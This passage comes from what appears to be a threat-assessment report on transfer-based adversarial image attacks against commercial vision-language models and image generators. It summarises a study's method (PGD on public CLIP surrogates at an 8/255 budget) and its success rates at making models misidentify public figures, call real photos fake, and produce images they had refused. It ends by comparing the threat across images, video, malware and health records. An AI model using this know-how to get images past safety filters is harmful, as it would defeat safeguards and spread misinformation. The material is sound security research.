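The method is about ten years old. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on several public CLIP models until those models represented the altered picture much as they would a different picture, and then relied on the attack transferring to the commercial models. The L∞ budget was usually 8/255. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick, along with image generators from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The table gives the main results, with ranges across models.

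| What the altered picture made the model do | Altered pictures | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake one public figure for another chosen one | 90 | 4 | 22.2–54.4% |
| Fail to recognise the public figure | 90 | 4 | 84.4–95.6% |
| Call a photograph of a real historical event fake | 8 | 6 | 37.5–100% |
| Make a cartoon of a nude image it had refused | 100 | 3 | 70–100% |
| Make an image of a public figure it had refused | 100 | 1 | 86% |
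| Make an edit to a picture of a woman that it allowed only for men | 100 | 1 | 81% |

The first two rows leave out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people in pictures. This policy gave only partial protection. When the researchers altered a screenshot of a news article whose title named its subject, both models named a different public figure.

The attacks worked less well on pictures with prominent text, which the models could often still read. Altering only the photograph in a news page failed against every model. Pictures of medicine boxes needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, which makes the changes easier to see, though an attentive viewer may notice traces even at 8/255. Long answers sometimes revealed the attack by describing something that wasn't in the picture. But an attacker can test several versions in private and publish only one that works, so a moderate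 success rate may be enough.

How much imperceptibility matters depends on who looks at the picture. Someone who reads a fact-check or medical advice sees the picture next to the answer, and a visible oddity could make them suspicious. A dishonest seller who alters a product photograph needs it to look routine if someone investigates later. But an attacker who wants to get a banned image past a filter can make visible changes as long as people can still recognise what it shows, much like the pirated boxing match. The high rates for filter evasion are therefore not good evidence against the sceptics' main objection. The identity results are better evidence, although the attacker got the chosen name in only about a fifth to a half of cases.

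The sceptics' question about effort also remains, since someone who wants to spread a false claim can more easily write it themselves or forge a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The attack's advantage is that an answer Grok posts publicly is harder to dismiss as a forgery. Zhang and colleagues measured the models' answers but not how many readers would believe them or notice the perturbation, and they describe no real attacker using the method. They reported their findings to xAI, which runs Grok, in February 2026 and say they received no response.

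### Images, video, malware and health records compared

The case for worrying about gradient attacks differs between the four kinds of data.

| Data | Who has a motive | What the attacker controls | Existing safeguards | Evidence from real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Phishers, spammers, dishonest sellers, people spreading false claims | The whole picture, and often the chance to test it | Account checks, limits on queries, human review | Blurring, cropping and similar tricks; no confirmed gradient attack |
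| Video | People who stream pirated broadcasts | The whole upload, but rarely someone else's camera feed | Copyright filters | Cropping and re-filming; no confirmed gradient attack |
| Malware | Criminals | The whole program, as long as it still works | Signatures, analysts, several kinds of detector | Disguised code is common; no confirmed gradient attack |
| Health records | Providers and insurers with money at stake | Records and images they produce themselves | Audits and comparison with earlier records | Billing fraud exists; no known attack on a model |

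Malware authors have the clearest motive and have been evading detectors for decades, but they already have simple disguises that work. Image attacks on vision-language models seem the most likely to move from research to real use. Anyone can submit an image to these models, the surrogate models are public, and in some settings the attack works only if people don't notice the change. There is good evidence that these attacks work on commercial models, but all of it comes from researchers.

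Someone who uploads a pirated film can alter every frame, but an attacker who wants to fool a surveillance camera has to intercept its feed or put something in front of the lens. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical adversarial objects often worked in one frame and failed in the next, so a system could treat rapidly changing answers as a sign of an attack. The perturbation attacks on video classifiers described earlier have worked only in experiments.

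The evidence of real attacks is weakest for health records. Providers and insurers have the financial motives described earlier, but forgery is usually easier than attacking the model.
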